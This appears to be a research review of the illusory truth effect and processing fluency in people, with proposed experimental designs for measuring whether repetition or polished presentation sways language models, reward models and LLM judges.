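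These people accept 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, so they are not distinguishing between them. Their 58% accuracy comes from a response bias toward accepting statements, which helps when most statements are true. If they accepted everything, they would be right 90% of the time. In a typical experiment, half the statements are true, so the same bias gives 50% accuracy however strong it is.

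Ease of processing helps people tell true statements from false ones only if it is more common among the true ones. Suppose half of all statements are true, and 80% of the true ones feel easy but only 40% of the false ones do. An easy statement then has a 67% chance of being true. If falsehoods circulate more widely and the percentages are reversed, the chance drops to 33%. Reber and Unkelbach's article includes a more extreme case from a reviewer, in which only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true. Even if a third of the true statements feel easy and only one in a thousand of the false ones do, an easy statement has just a 25% chance of being true.

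Reber and Unkelbach argue that people encounter mainly true statements. A pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so the true figure should come up more often than any particular false one. Speakers also mostly try to say what they believe. As evidence, Reber and Unkelbach cite a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and a professional database, which found errors in less than 2% of cases. An encyclopaedia is a favourable example, and advertisers and propagandists have reasons to repeat claims regardless of their truth. Whether ease is a valid cue to truth therefore depends on where the statements a person encounters come from.

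### Does knowledge come before fluency?

The calculation leaves out what people already know. Treating easy processing as a sign of truth is harmless for obscure trivia but becomes a problem if it overrides knowledge. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) tested whether it does, and found that repetition raised belief even in statements that participants showed they knew to be false. To find out how, Fazio and colleagues compared two multinomial processing trees.

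A multinomial processing tree describes each answer as the end of a path through several branches. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the predicted share of "true" answers is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in "true". Researchers fit the branch probabilities to the answers people gave. Both trees have three such probabilities: *K* for retrieving the relevant knowledge and answering correctly, *F* for relying on fluency and answering "true", and *G* for guessing "true".

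If knowledge comes first, people search their memory and use fluency only when the search fails:

P("true" | true statement) = *K* + (1 − *K*)*F* + (1 − *K*)(1 − *F*)*G*

P("true" | false statement) = (1 − *K*)*F* + (1 − *K*)(1 − *F*)*G*

If fluency comes first, people consult their knowledge only when they have not already relied on fluency:

P("true" | true statement) = *F* + (1 − *F*)*K* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

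P("true" | false statement) = *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

Suppose that *K* is 0.6 and *G* is 0.5, and that repetition raises *F* from 0 to 0.2.

| Statements and model | "True" answers to true statements | "True" answers to false statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, either model | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 84% | 24% | 60 points |
| Repeated, fluency first | 84% | 36% | 48 points |

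If people consult their knowledge first, repetition produces only response bias, and the difference between how often they judge true and false statements to be true stays equal to *K*. If they rely on fluency first, the difference falls to (1 − *F*)*K*, so they become worse at telling true statements from false ones. The two models make the same predictions for true statements, so a good test needs falsehoods that people clearly know to be false.

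When the two models were compared in 2015, only the fluency-first model fitted the data, not the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, 2025) identified two faults in that comparison. The knowledge-first model had no unique solution, because relying on fluency and guessing "true" lead to the same answers once knowledge has failed. Both models also assumed that people recognize true and false statements equally well. But someone who remembers that desert animals sleep by day can match that memory directly to a statement that they do. To reject the claim that they sleep at night, the person must retrieve that memory from a poorer cue and notice the conflict.

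Shechter and Klauer corrected both faults and refitted the models to seven existing datasets, but neither model was clearly better. They also point out that the 2015 study counted a falsehood as "known" if as few as 60% of people in an earlier sample had answered it correctly, so many participants may not have known it.

They then ran an experiment with 198 people, using true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition had a smaller effect on the implausible falsehoods (*d* = 0.17) than on the plausible ones (0.25) or the true statements (0.37). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model fitted them poorly, even with extra allowances for implausible statements.

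A second experiment with 126 people made knowledge easier to retrieve. Before judging whether a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, for example, some participants read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Useful hints made participants much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Shechter and Klauer count this experiment as evidence for the knowledge-first model because that model fitted better, but its fit was also poor (*p* = 0.001, where a low value means a mismatch). Repetition had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, the opposite of what both models predict.

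Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, reached a different verdict using more ordinary trivia. In three experiments with 170, 208 and 240 people, they told participants that most of the statements were true or that most were false. This should change how often people guess "true" without changing what they know. The last experiment, which also paid the most for correct answers, gave these results among people who expected 75% of statements to be true:

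| Type of statement | "True" answers when new | "True" answers when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Known, true | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| Known, false | 29.2% | 43.9% |
| Unknown, true | 62.4% | 74.5% |
| Unknown, false | 52.2% | 63.6% |

Repetition reduced the difference in acceptance between known truths and known falsehoods from 51.6 to 43.5 percentage points, as expected if fluency comes first. For unknown statements, the difference hardly changed. Part of the reduction for known statements may come from measuring in percentages, since acceptance of known truths had less room to rise. On the probit scale that Aktepe and Heck used, repetition raised acceptance by about 0.28 standard deviations for known truths and 0.39 for known falsehoods, a smaller difference than the percentages suggest.

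The fluency-first model fitted all three experiments. The original knowledge-first model failed in the second and third, but a version that allowed unequal knowledge of true and false statements was not rejected at the strict threshold Schmidt and Heck had set in advance. When they allowed for differences between individuals, that version did best in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model did best in the third. With unequal knowledge, the knowledge-first model also fitted the 2015 data. Knowledge thus seems to limit the effect when a claim is absurd, but for ordinary trivia it remains unsettled whether people rely first on knowledge or on fluency. The order may also differ between people. Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) found in *Competing cues* that older adults rely on their knowledge even when a statement is easy to process.

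Schmidt and Heck also found a problem that affects both models. Telling people that most statements were true should have changed only *G*, but in the third experiment it raised the fluency-first model's estimate of *F* for repeated statements from 0.08 to 0.26. Being told this does not make a statement easier to read, so *F* may include familiarity, recognition or coherence, or reflect how far people trust any of these cues when they expect statements to be true.

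## Typeface, contrast, rhyme and accent

Repetition makes a statement easier to read, but it also leaves a memory of the statement, so experiments on repetition cannot isolate the effect of ease. Psychologists have therefore varied the print colour, the typeface, the speaker's accent and the sound of the words to make the same claim easier or harder to process at the first encounter. If people take ease from any source as a sign of truth, these changes should affect truth ratings much as repetition does.

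### Text colour

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Half named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. Students judged the blue and red statements true more often than chance, and the others at chance level. The difference was about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the corrected average effect of repetition.

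According to *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025), the students favoured the clearer statements whether or not they were true, which points to response bias rather than a loss of ability to tell true statements from false ones. The paper also describes an experiment in which people associated green with "true" and red with "false", but only when both colours appeared in the same context, so colour can carry a meaning of its own. In the 1999 experiment, these associations would have worked against the effect of clarity, because red was one of the clear colours and green one of the faint ones.

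Unkelbach also found an effect of contrast in the experiments described earlier. The effects in the second experiment were between 1.09 and 1.65 standard deviations, but they followed a training phase in which contrast reliably indicated whether a statement was true. They are evidence of how quickly people learn such a rule, not of how much contrast matters without training.

Vogel and colleagues directly compared the effects of contrast and repetition. They showed people trivia statements and later tested them on paraphrases of those statements mixed with new ones, half in high contrast and half in low. In the first experiment, 132 people rated how true the test statements were and another 132 rated how pretty they looked. In the second, 102 people gave both kinds of rating, but learned which one to give only after each statement disappeared, so they had to attend to both its content and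 its appearance. All ratings were on six-point scales.

| Rating | Experiment | Gain from high contrast | Gain from repeated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Truth | 2 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Beauty | 1 | 1.00 | Not significant |
| Beauty | 2 | 1.28 | 0.16 |

Contrast significantly affected truth ratings in both experiments, but repeating the content had an effect three to four times as large. Contrast had the larger effect on beauty ratings. This supports the hypothesis that people rely mainly on the kind of fluency that seems relevant to the question.

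A reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues argues in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that a smaller effect of colour contrast does not make perceptual fluency weaker than conceptual fluency, because nobody has calibrated the two treatments to feel equally easy. A fainter grey might have had a larger effect, and a less exact paraphrase a smaller one. The contrast was strong enough to move the beauty ratings by a whole point, which partly addresses this objection. But people may dislike pale lettering for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to read, so these ratings do not measure ease. It is safer to conclude only that ordinary differences in contrast affect truth ratings less than one earlier encounter with the content does.

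### Changes from hard to easy

In most of these experiments, each participant sees both clear and faint statements, because people differ in how high they rate statements in general, and comparing each person with themselves removes that difference. In the first experiment by Vogel and colleagues, the gain of 0.10 points in truth ratings had a standard error of about 0.035 and was clearly distinguishable from zero. If one group of 132 people had seen only clear statements and another group only faint ones, the standard error would have been about 0.09, and the same gain would not have been clearly distinguishable from zero.

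There may also be a psychological reason. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond less to how easy something is to process than to a change in ease or a departure from what they expected. They compare this to lifting a barbell that looks heavy but is made of light plastic, where the lifter notices the weight only because it is surprising. On this account, a reader who has seen only clear print has no reason to notice that the next sentence is clear.

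In 2008, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke showed people several statements at one level of contrast, then a statement at either the same level or the other. After a switch, high-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones by about half a standard deviation. Without a switch, contrast had no effect. Wänke and Hansen report a similar pattern for moral judgments. People found acts such as a family eating its dead dog less objectionable when a clearly printed description followed faint ones.

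This account could also explain the finding, mentioned earlier, that repetition affected truth judgments only when a test mixed repeated and new statements. Wänke and Hansen report the same pattern for liking. They concede that most experiments cannot separate the effect of ease from the effect of a change in ease. An awkward typeface, for example, is both hard to read and harder to read than people expect when they start a text.

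Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the 2008 result in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast before a switch, and in one condition they added a phase for calibrating the colours. Neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected truth judgments, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which indicates that higher contrast had made reading easier. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

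The faster reading rules out the simplest explanation for the failure, that the two sets of colours were too similar. The online setting is not a good explanation either, because Vogel and colleagues recruited people online and found an effect. They also suggested that contrast might matter more when people have no better cue, such as repetition. Aktepe and Heck's studies relied on contrast alone, which should have favoured the effect, but it still did not appear. The effect may be real but small, or it may depend on a condition nobody has identified.

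### Hard-to-read typefaces

Researchers have studied typeface more often as an influence on liking or willingness than on belief. Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues reviewed 30 experimental studies in *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (2017). In one study, people who read exercise instructions in Arial expected the exercise to take less time than those who read them in a brush-style typeface, and were more willing to take it up. In another, people preferred a wine whose label had more readable lettering. Okuhara and colleagues conclude that fluency has a uniform, favourable effect on judgment, but only three of the 30 studies asked about truth, and only one of those, by Reber and Schwarz, varied the statements' legibility.

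A separate experiment by Parks and Toth in 2006 tested whether typeface affects truth judgments and found no significant overall effect. Typeface mattered only in combination with another factor, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Later authors nevertheless often cite the experiment as evidence that people believe statements more when the type is readable.

Other researchers have proposed that hard-to-read type has a benefit. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave people short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the right answer is five. People did better when the problems were in a difficult typeface. Alter and colleagues argued that the difficulty of reading makes people reconsider their first answer.

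Reber and Schwarz's result implies that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is printed clearly. Alter and colleagues' result would mean something different, that unclear print makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If both were correct, poor legibility would reduce belief in false claims in two ways, and a designer could fight misinformation by making text slightly harder to read.

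The benefit has not held up. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with later replications and found no improvement in the number of problems people solved. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* reports that Thompson and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing the result with reasoning problems. The same paper criticizes studies on both sides for measuring only the proportion of correct answers, which can hide a change in response bias. Antes and colleagues mention that, in research on memory for hard-to-read material, unusual lettering may attract attention because it is distinctive rather than because it is difficult.

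### Rhyme, accent and photographs

Rhyme changes the words themselves, ideally without changing their meaning. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked people how accurately various sayings describe human behaviour. Some read "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", while others read "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate, but the advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned them to separate a saying's poetic form from its content.

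The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* reports that the researchers collected 30 rhyming sayings that neither they nor the participants knew, and replaced the last word of each with a synonym. For example, "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*, a summary on a commercial website, reports a sample of 100 people.

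The sayings had to be unfamiliar because people trust well-known ones more. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) report that American students rated a familiar saying about choosing companions as more accurate than a new sentence making the same claim, "People with divergent interests and personalities tend to be drawn to one another". The familiar saying may have been easier to process, or the students may have reasoned that a saying would not have survived so long if it had no truth in it.

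Using unfamiliar sayings controls for familiarity but not for the choice of synonyms. "Unmasks" is a rarer word than "reveals", and changing the last word can spoil the rhythm as well as the rhyme. Readers may also find the revised saying clumsy because the original was written around its rhyme. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people believe well-made sayings than that rhyme itself persuades them. In Filkuková and Klempe's (2013) later experiments with advertising slogans, rhyme did not have an advantage in every comparison.

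Accent affects how easily people process speech, as legibility does for print. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) played people trivia statements read by native speakers and by speakers with foreign accents. To guard against the possibility that listeners trusted foreigners less, they told listeners that the speakers were only reading statements someone else had supplied. Listeners still rated the accented statements as less true. However, prejudice against a speaker may persist even when people know that the words are not the speaker's own. Souza and Markman (2013) found no effect of accent on similar judgments.

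Photographs seem to have a more dependable effect, but it is less clear that ease of processing is the cause. In 2012, Eryn Newman and colleagues showed that a related photograph can make a claim seem truer even when it provides no evidence. For instance, a picture of a thermometer can make people more likely to believe that the metal inside is magnesium, though the picture doesn't show which metal it is. The picture may make the claim easier to imagine. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) suggest that photographs also help people generate "pseudoevidence", details that feel like support for the claim but are not.

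King-Nyberg (2025), in *The photo-truthiness effect*, again found that people judged claims true more often when a photograph accompanied them. Showing the photographs in a separate phase before the truth judgments did not make the effect significantly larger. Some photographs, however, made claims seem less true. A general increase in ease of processing does not readily explain those reversals, but pseudoevidence might, because a picture can also bring to mind reasons to doubt a claim.

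### What a weak human effect predicts for models

The evidence for an effect of repetition is much stronger than for any of these treatments. Its average effect remained positive after Ye and colleagues corrected for selective publication. Too few experiments have tested how contrast, rhyme or accent affects truth ratings to make a reliable correction of that kind. Schmidt and Heck likewise call the effect of repetition very robust and the results for visual contrast mixed.

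Detecting small effects in people also takes many participants. An experiment with two separate groups needs about 115 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, and about 930 in each for an effect of 0.13. A language model can rate thousands of statements in several versions at little cost, so sample size is much less of an obstacle. However, giving the model each statement in a fresh prompt could be a problem, because the human effect may depend on changes in ease from one statement to the next.

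The larger difficulty is knowing what result to expect. A model that ignored the presentation of a claim would not differ clearly from people, since Aktepe and Heck's participants ignored it too. If a model gave much higher truth ratings to claims in bold type, the effect would be larger than most of those found in people, and researchers would need to look for its cause in the model's training. People's preferences are one possible cause, because reward models learn from judgments about which answer is better, not only about which is true. In Vogel and colleagues' experiments, contrast raised beauty ratings by a point or more but truth ratings by at most a quarter of a point.

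## Experimental designs that can be carried over to models

Most parts of a truth-rating experiment on people have a counterpart for language models. The main differences arise because a language model was trained on a large share of the internet before the experiment begins and retains nothing between API calls.

### Parts of the repetition experiment

Researchers pretest their statements to find ones that seem neither clearly true nor clearly false. Henderson and colleagues used statements with average pretest ratings between 3.50 and 4.53 on a seven-point scale. Trivia that British adults do not know may be familiar to a language model, so the pretest has to use the model under study. If the model's developer makes token probabilities available, researchers can also detect changes too small to show in its answers. For example, a rise in the probability of "true" from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly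 doubles the odds but would almost never change a sampled answer.

Ideally, each statement has a true and a false version, such as "The Philippines has a bicameral legislature" and "The Philippines has a tricameral legislature", so that differences in subject can't explain differences in how the true and false statements are judged. Ye and colleagues describe a stricter kind of matching, in which people accept both versions equally often. Such pairs suit a test of bias, but a test for lost discrimination needs statements that the rater judges correctly somewhat more often than chance, because discrimination can't fall if the rater already can't tell the two versions apart.

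A statement is either repeated or new for any one participant, so researchers have to assign statements to these roles at random or in rotation. Otherwise, the repeated statements might be more plausible to begin with. Henderson and colleagues divided their statements into eight sets, each half true and half false, and rotated the sets across participants. A language model allows a closer comparison because it retains nothing between calls. Researchers can present the same statement as repeated in one call and as new in another, then subtract one rating from the other.

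The exposure task should not mention truth; the model could, for example, sort the statements by topic. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.42 standard deviations when the exposure task was unrelated to truth, but by only 0.10 when it involved judging truth. If a language model rated truth during exposure, that rating would also stay in the prompt, and the model could copy it. When the statement to be rated is new, the model should first sort the same number of other statements, so that the prompts for new and repeated statements differ as little as possible.

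Researchers also randomize the order of the statements in each phase so that the repeated ones do not cluster at the start or end. With a model, they should reverse the rating scale in half of the calls, so that 7 means "definitely true" in one half and "definitely false" in the other. A tendency to give familiar text higher numbers then cancels out.

Researchers can distinguish an illusory truth effect from a mere exposure effect by asking for ratings of other attributes in separate calls, as Griffin and colleagues did with importance, interest and sentiment. If repetition raises truth ratings by 0.6 points and importance ratings by 0.1, then 0.5 points are specific to truth. If it raises both by 0.6, the ratings give no evidence of an illusory truth effect in particular. The statistical test has to compare the two gains directly, because a significant gain in truth and a non-significant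 gain in importance may hardly differ.

### Measuring bias and discrimination

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of bias and discrimination. Both are calculated from the hit rate, *H*, which is the share of true statements that the rater calls true, and the false alarm rate, *F*, which is the share of false statements that the rater calls true.

The theory assumes that each statement gives the rater some amount of evidence for its truth. The amounts follow one bell curve for true statements and another, equally wide, for false ones. The rater answers "true" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Two formulas then describe the rater:

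*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves, which is 0 for a rater who accepts true and false statements equally often. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for a rater biased toward "true" and positive for one biased toward "false".

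In a hypothetical experiment, a model judges equal numbers of true and false statements that are new, are repeated, or have some words scrambled.

| Statements | True ones called true | False ones called true | Correct answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Repeated | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Garbled | 55% | 45% | 55% | 0.25 | 0 |

For the new statements, *z*(60%) is 0.253 and *z*(40%) is −0.253, so *d′* is 0.51 and *c* is 0. Repetition leaves *d′* almost unchanged and moves *c* to −0.26, a shift toward answering "true". Garbling halves *d′* and leaves *c* at 0, so the model tells true statements from false ones less well but still has no bias toward either answer.

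The human results in Schmidt and Heck's last experiment look mostly like the second row. For known statements, *c* calculated from the paper's percentages is −0.16 when the statements are new and −0.50 when they are repeated, while *d′* falls only from 1.42 to 1.30. For unknown statements, *c* changes by a similar amount and *d′* rises slightly, from 0.26 to 0.31.

Loss of discrimination is harder to detect than bias. Suppose the model answers once per statement and researchers use different statements in each condition. They would need about 190 true and 190 false statements per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in *c* in the invented example. Detecting the change in *d′*, which is almost the same size, would take about 770 of each. A study with 200 of each could therefore find the bias and miss the loss of discrimination, so its report should give the margin of error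 for *d′* before concluding that discrimination was unaffected.

The formulas also fail when a rater accepts all or none of the statements in a category, since *z*(100%) and *z*(0%) are infinite. Hubeny and colleagues replaced a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of statements. With 20 statements, a perfect hit rate becomes 97.5%. Models that answer nearly everything correctly often need this correction, and their *d′* can then depend heavily on it.

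*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models' decisions about when to act, counting action at the right time as a hit and action at the wrong time as a false alarm. The formulas can be used even if a model does not perceive evidence as a person does. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses signal detection theory to measure performance, not to explain how language models process questions. Unlike the processing trees fitted to human answers, the formulas also do not require an assumption about whether knowledge or fluency comes first.

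### Crossing correctness with presentation

Judges and reward models usually evaluate whole answers, so an experiment on them can pair each question with four answers: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. The table shows invented scores for two reward models.

| Answer | Model A, plain | Model A, polished | Model B, plain | Model B, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
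| Correct | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Model A scores polished answers one point higher whether or not they are correct, so the correct answer still leads the incorrect one by 0.5. This resembles response bias. In Model B, polishing both answers shrinks the correct answer's lead from 1.0 to 0.1, which resembles a loss of discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

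Both models score the polished wrong answer above the plain correct one, and both rank every other pair of a correct and a wrong answer correctly. If the two answers have the same style, Model A's bonus for polish cancels out. If only the correct answer is polished, the bonus helps it win, and even a model that scored only polish would rank the pair correctly. Accuracy and polish favor different answers only when a plain correct answer is paired with a polished wrong one, so this pair tests whether presentation can override correctness. Distinguishing Model A from Model B requires all four scores.

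*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) uses a larger version of this design for reward models. GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per question. "Easy accuracy" covers the three pairs in which the correct answer has the richer style, "normal accuracy" the three in which the styles match, and "hard accuracy" the three in which the incorrect answer has the richer style.

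Some errors consist of a single wrong word. One answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and another says "entanglement" instead. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. When the wrong answer ended with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a reward model on a public set of preferences. The model's accuracy was 87.6% on easy pairs, where the correct answer had the richer style, 70.6% on normal pairs, where the styles matched, and 42.4%, worse than chance, on hard pairs, where the wrong answer had the richer style. The function *z* converts these accuracies to 1.16, 0.54 and −0.19 standard deviations. By this measure, a richer style was worth between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, slightly more than being correct, which was worth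 about half a standard deviation when styles matched. These estimates are rough because they treat all the pairs as equally difficult, which they are not.

The same crossed design works for judges that accept or reject a single answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or violated one, and the prompt always included a customer review that exposed the violation. They varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its recommendation, from no account of checking to a detailed walkthrough of every criterion. They counted rejecting a wrong recommendation as a hit, so a negative *c* in their study means a bias toward rejecting.

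Chen and colleagues conclude that the detailed account made the models more likely to reject recommendations but no worse at telling good ones from bad. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations without an account and 60% with a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. *d′* rose from 2.42 to 2.66, while *c* moved from −0.94 to −1.59.

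The shift toward rejection is well supported, since false rejections rose with the level of detail no matter which task the researchers left out. The evidence that *d′* stayed stable is weaker. The models missed four of the 285 wrong recommendations (1.4%) that came without an account, and none that came with a detailed one. If they had missed four in both conditions, *d′* would have fallen to about 1.9. Because the models caught nearly all the errors, a few judgments determine whether discrimination seems stable. A better test would use errors that are harder to spot.

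### Checking that a rewrite kept the content

These designs work only if the plain and polished versions contain the same information. Liu and colleagues made their short answers by having GPT-4o summarize the long ones. For their chat questions, correct answers in the short style average 40 tokens, while wrong answers in the richest style average 489. The longer text may include many true and useful details besides its error, and a reward model that scores it higher may be responding to those details. Length also differs within a style, since the long plain-text answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong.

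Mechanical edits can change how a text is presented without changing its claims. For example, a short program can add or remove bold markers and leave the words the same. Chen and colleagues generated their accounts from templates and kept the rest of the prompt identical. Changes of tone or length require rewriting, so researchers have to list the factual claims in each version and have someone who does not know which is the original check that the lists match. They should also confirm that the incorrect version still contains its error, since a language model asked to polish a text may correct it.

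Rewriting a text to change one feature can change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, which should make no difference to their quality. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review full of typing errors scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which made it look as if the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect of the vowel, because both have clean spelling.

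The method assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the intended change. Spelling corrections can meet the first condition, but changes to content often will not. A model asked to lengthen an answer tends to add facts, and a model asked to shorten one has to drop some, so a second rewrite would not cancel the difference. The method is useful alongside a check of the claims but cannot replace it.

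Even if each rewrite is faithful, the wrong answers as a group may have a recognizable style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests for this by training simple classifiers to separate good answers from bad ones using only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", or only features such as sentence length and punctuation. If such a classifier does much better than chance on new answers, a reward model could do well without judging the content. The paper also checks whether reward models still prefer the same answers after paraphrasing.

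### Controls that only models need

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the exposure and test phases must be in the same prompt unless researchers train the model further on the statements. In a shared prompt, the first appearance of a statement is still available word for word when the model rates it, whereas a person has only a fading memory of it. Putting unrelated text between the phases increases the distance between them but does not reproduce the forgetting that would occur in a person over a week. Researchers can control for topic with a prompt that mentions the same people and places without making the claim. If the rating rises just as much, the topic caused the increase, not the repeated claim.

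Models may have already seen the statements that an experiment treats as new. Henderson and colleagues put their materials online, so models may have trained on the statements, possibly along with the answers. This prior exposure does not create a false repetition effect if each statement appears in both conditions, but it could hide a real one, since one more encounter may add little after thousands. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the statements by Griffin and colleagues because those are not available online, but cautioned that the training data may express the same facts in other words. Claims about invented places and people would avoid the overlap, but they are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense, so an experiment using them can measure a shift toward "true" but not a loss of the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

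Position effects can be larger than the effect under study. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models released in 2024 and found that option order determined 30% to 66% of their choices in pairwise comparisons. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, against 37% expected by chance. Newer models may do better, but researchers should still show a judge every pair in both orders and average the results. If the polished answer always comes first, a preference for the first position could look like a preference for polish. Order does not affect a reward model that scores each answer in a separate call.

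Researchers can also mistake repeated answers from one model for answers from many participants. Bouleimen and colleagues collected 336,000 ratings but found that identical prompts produced practically identical ratings, even at a setting meant to make the output more random. If there are *n* ratings in total, *m* for each statement, and ratings of the same statement have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative about the average is:

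effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a model rates 100 statements 30 times each, with a correlation of 0.95 between ratings of the same statement. The 3,000 ratings then carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and a researcher who treated them as coming from 3,000 participants would report a standard error about five times too small. Making the estimate more precise would require more statements rather than more runs of the same prompt. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treated their 4,551 judgments as clustered within 19 tasks. Even with thousands of statements, the result applies only to the model that rated them, and a claim about language models in general requires a sample of models.

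The instructions can also affect the result. Bouleimen and colleagues told their models to act as social media users, which makes sense for simulating people. But the training data includes decades of articles on the illusory truth effect, so a model playing a human participant might rate repeated statements higher because it predicts that a person would. Such ratings would be weak evidence of the verdicts the model gives when it works as a judge. Studies of judges should therefore use the instructions a judge would normally receive, and run the role-play version separately to see whether the effect depends on it.

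## What could count as fluency in a language model

Some of the treatments that make text easier for people to process, such as stronger print contrast, can't affect a model that receives text as tokens. Such a model also doesn't slow down over a hard passage. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes every token through the same layers, so it does about as much work on a rare word as on a common one. (A misspelled word often breaks into more tokens, and a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, may write more of them for a hard question.)

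If fluency has a counterpart in a language model, it is more likely to lie in how expected a text is than in how long the text takes to process. The argument for such a counterpart has two premises:

1. A language model gives a higher likelihood to text that repeats or resembles text it has already encountered.
2. The model's truth judgments depend partly on that likelihood.

It would follow that changing a claim's presentation can change the verdict even if the facts stay the same.

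In the human account, people notice that a statement is easy to process and take this feeling as a sign of truth. The argument skips this step, and researchers know of no feeling of ease in a language model. A model can compute a probability for each token as it reads a prompt, but later steps receive only its internal states, not these probabilities. Its verdict can therefore depend on likelihood only if those states contain some information about it.

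### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and people take longer to read words that a model gives a low probability. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reviews evidence that models with lower perplexity predict reading times better, but only up to about 2 billion tokens of training. Beyond that, the models become too good at predicting rare constructions that still slow people down. Current models train on trillions of tokens, so their perplexity is a poor guide to what a person would find easy, though it may still indicate what is familiar to the model.

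Perplexity doesn't match what people mean by fluent text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexity of several generated passages. A passage that repeats itself and one with very simple words and sentences have the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed passage that uses the word "carrot" to describe a sound has the highest.

A perplexity figure also doesn't show whether a word is false or misspelled. Suppose two versions of a ten-token statement differ only in the last token, which is 100 times as probable in the true version as in the false one. The false version's perplexity is then higher by a factor of 100^(1/10), or about 1.58. A typo that makes one token 100 times less probable, without changing the probabilities of the others, raises perplexity by the same factor.

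### Frequency in the training data

The number of times a claim appears in the training data is the closest equivalent to how often a person has encountered it. Most developers don't publish their data, so the cleanest tests use small models that researchers train from scratch.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on math problems with both correct and incorrect worked solutions. In one condition, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. When correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, models from 3.5 million to 3 billion parameters showed no preference for the correct ones. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the incorrect solution was more probable in 72% of pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. When 80% followed it, this rose to 90%. The rule was equally false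 in each case, so the change in likelihood came from frequency alone.

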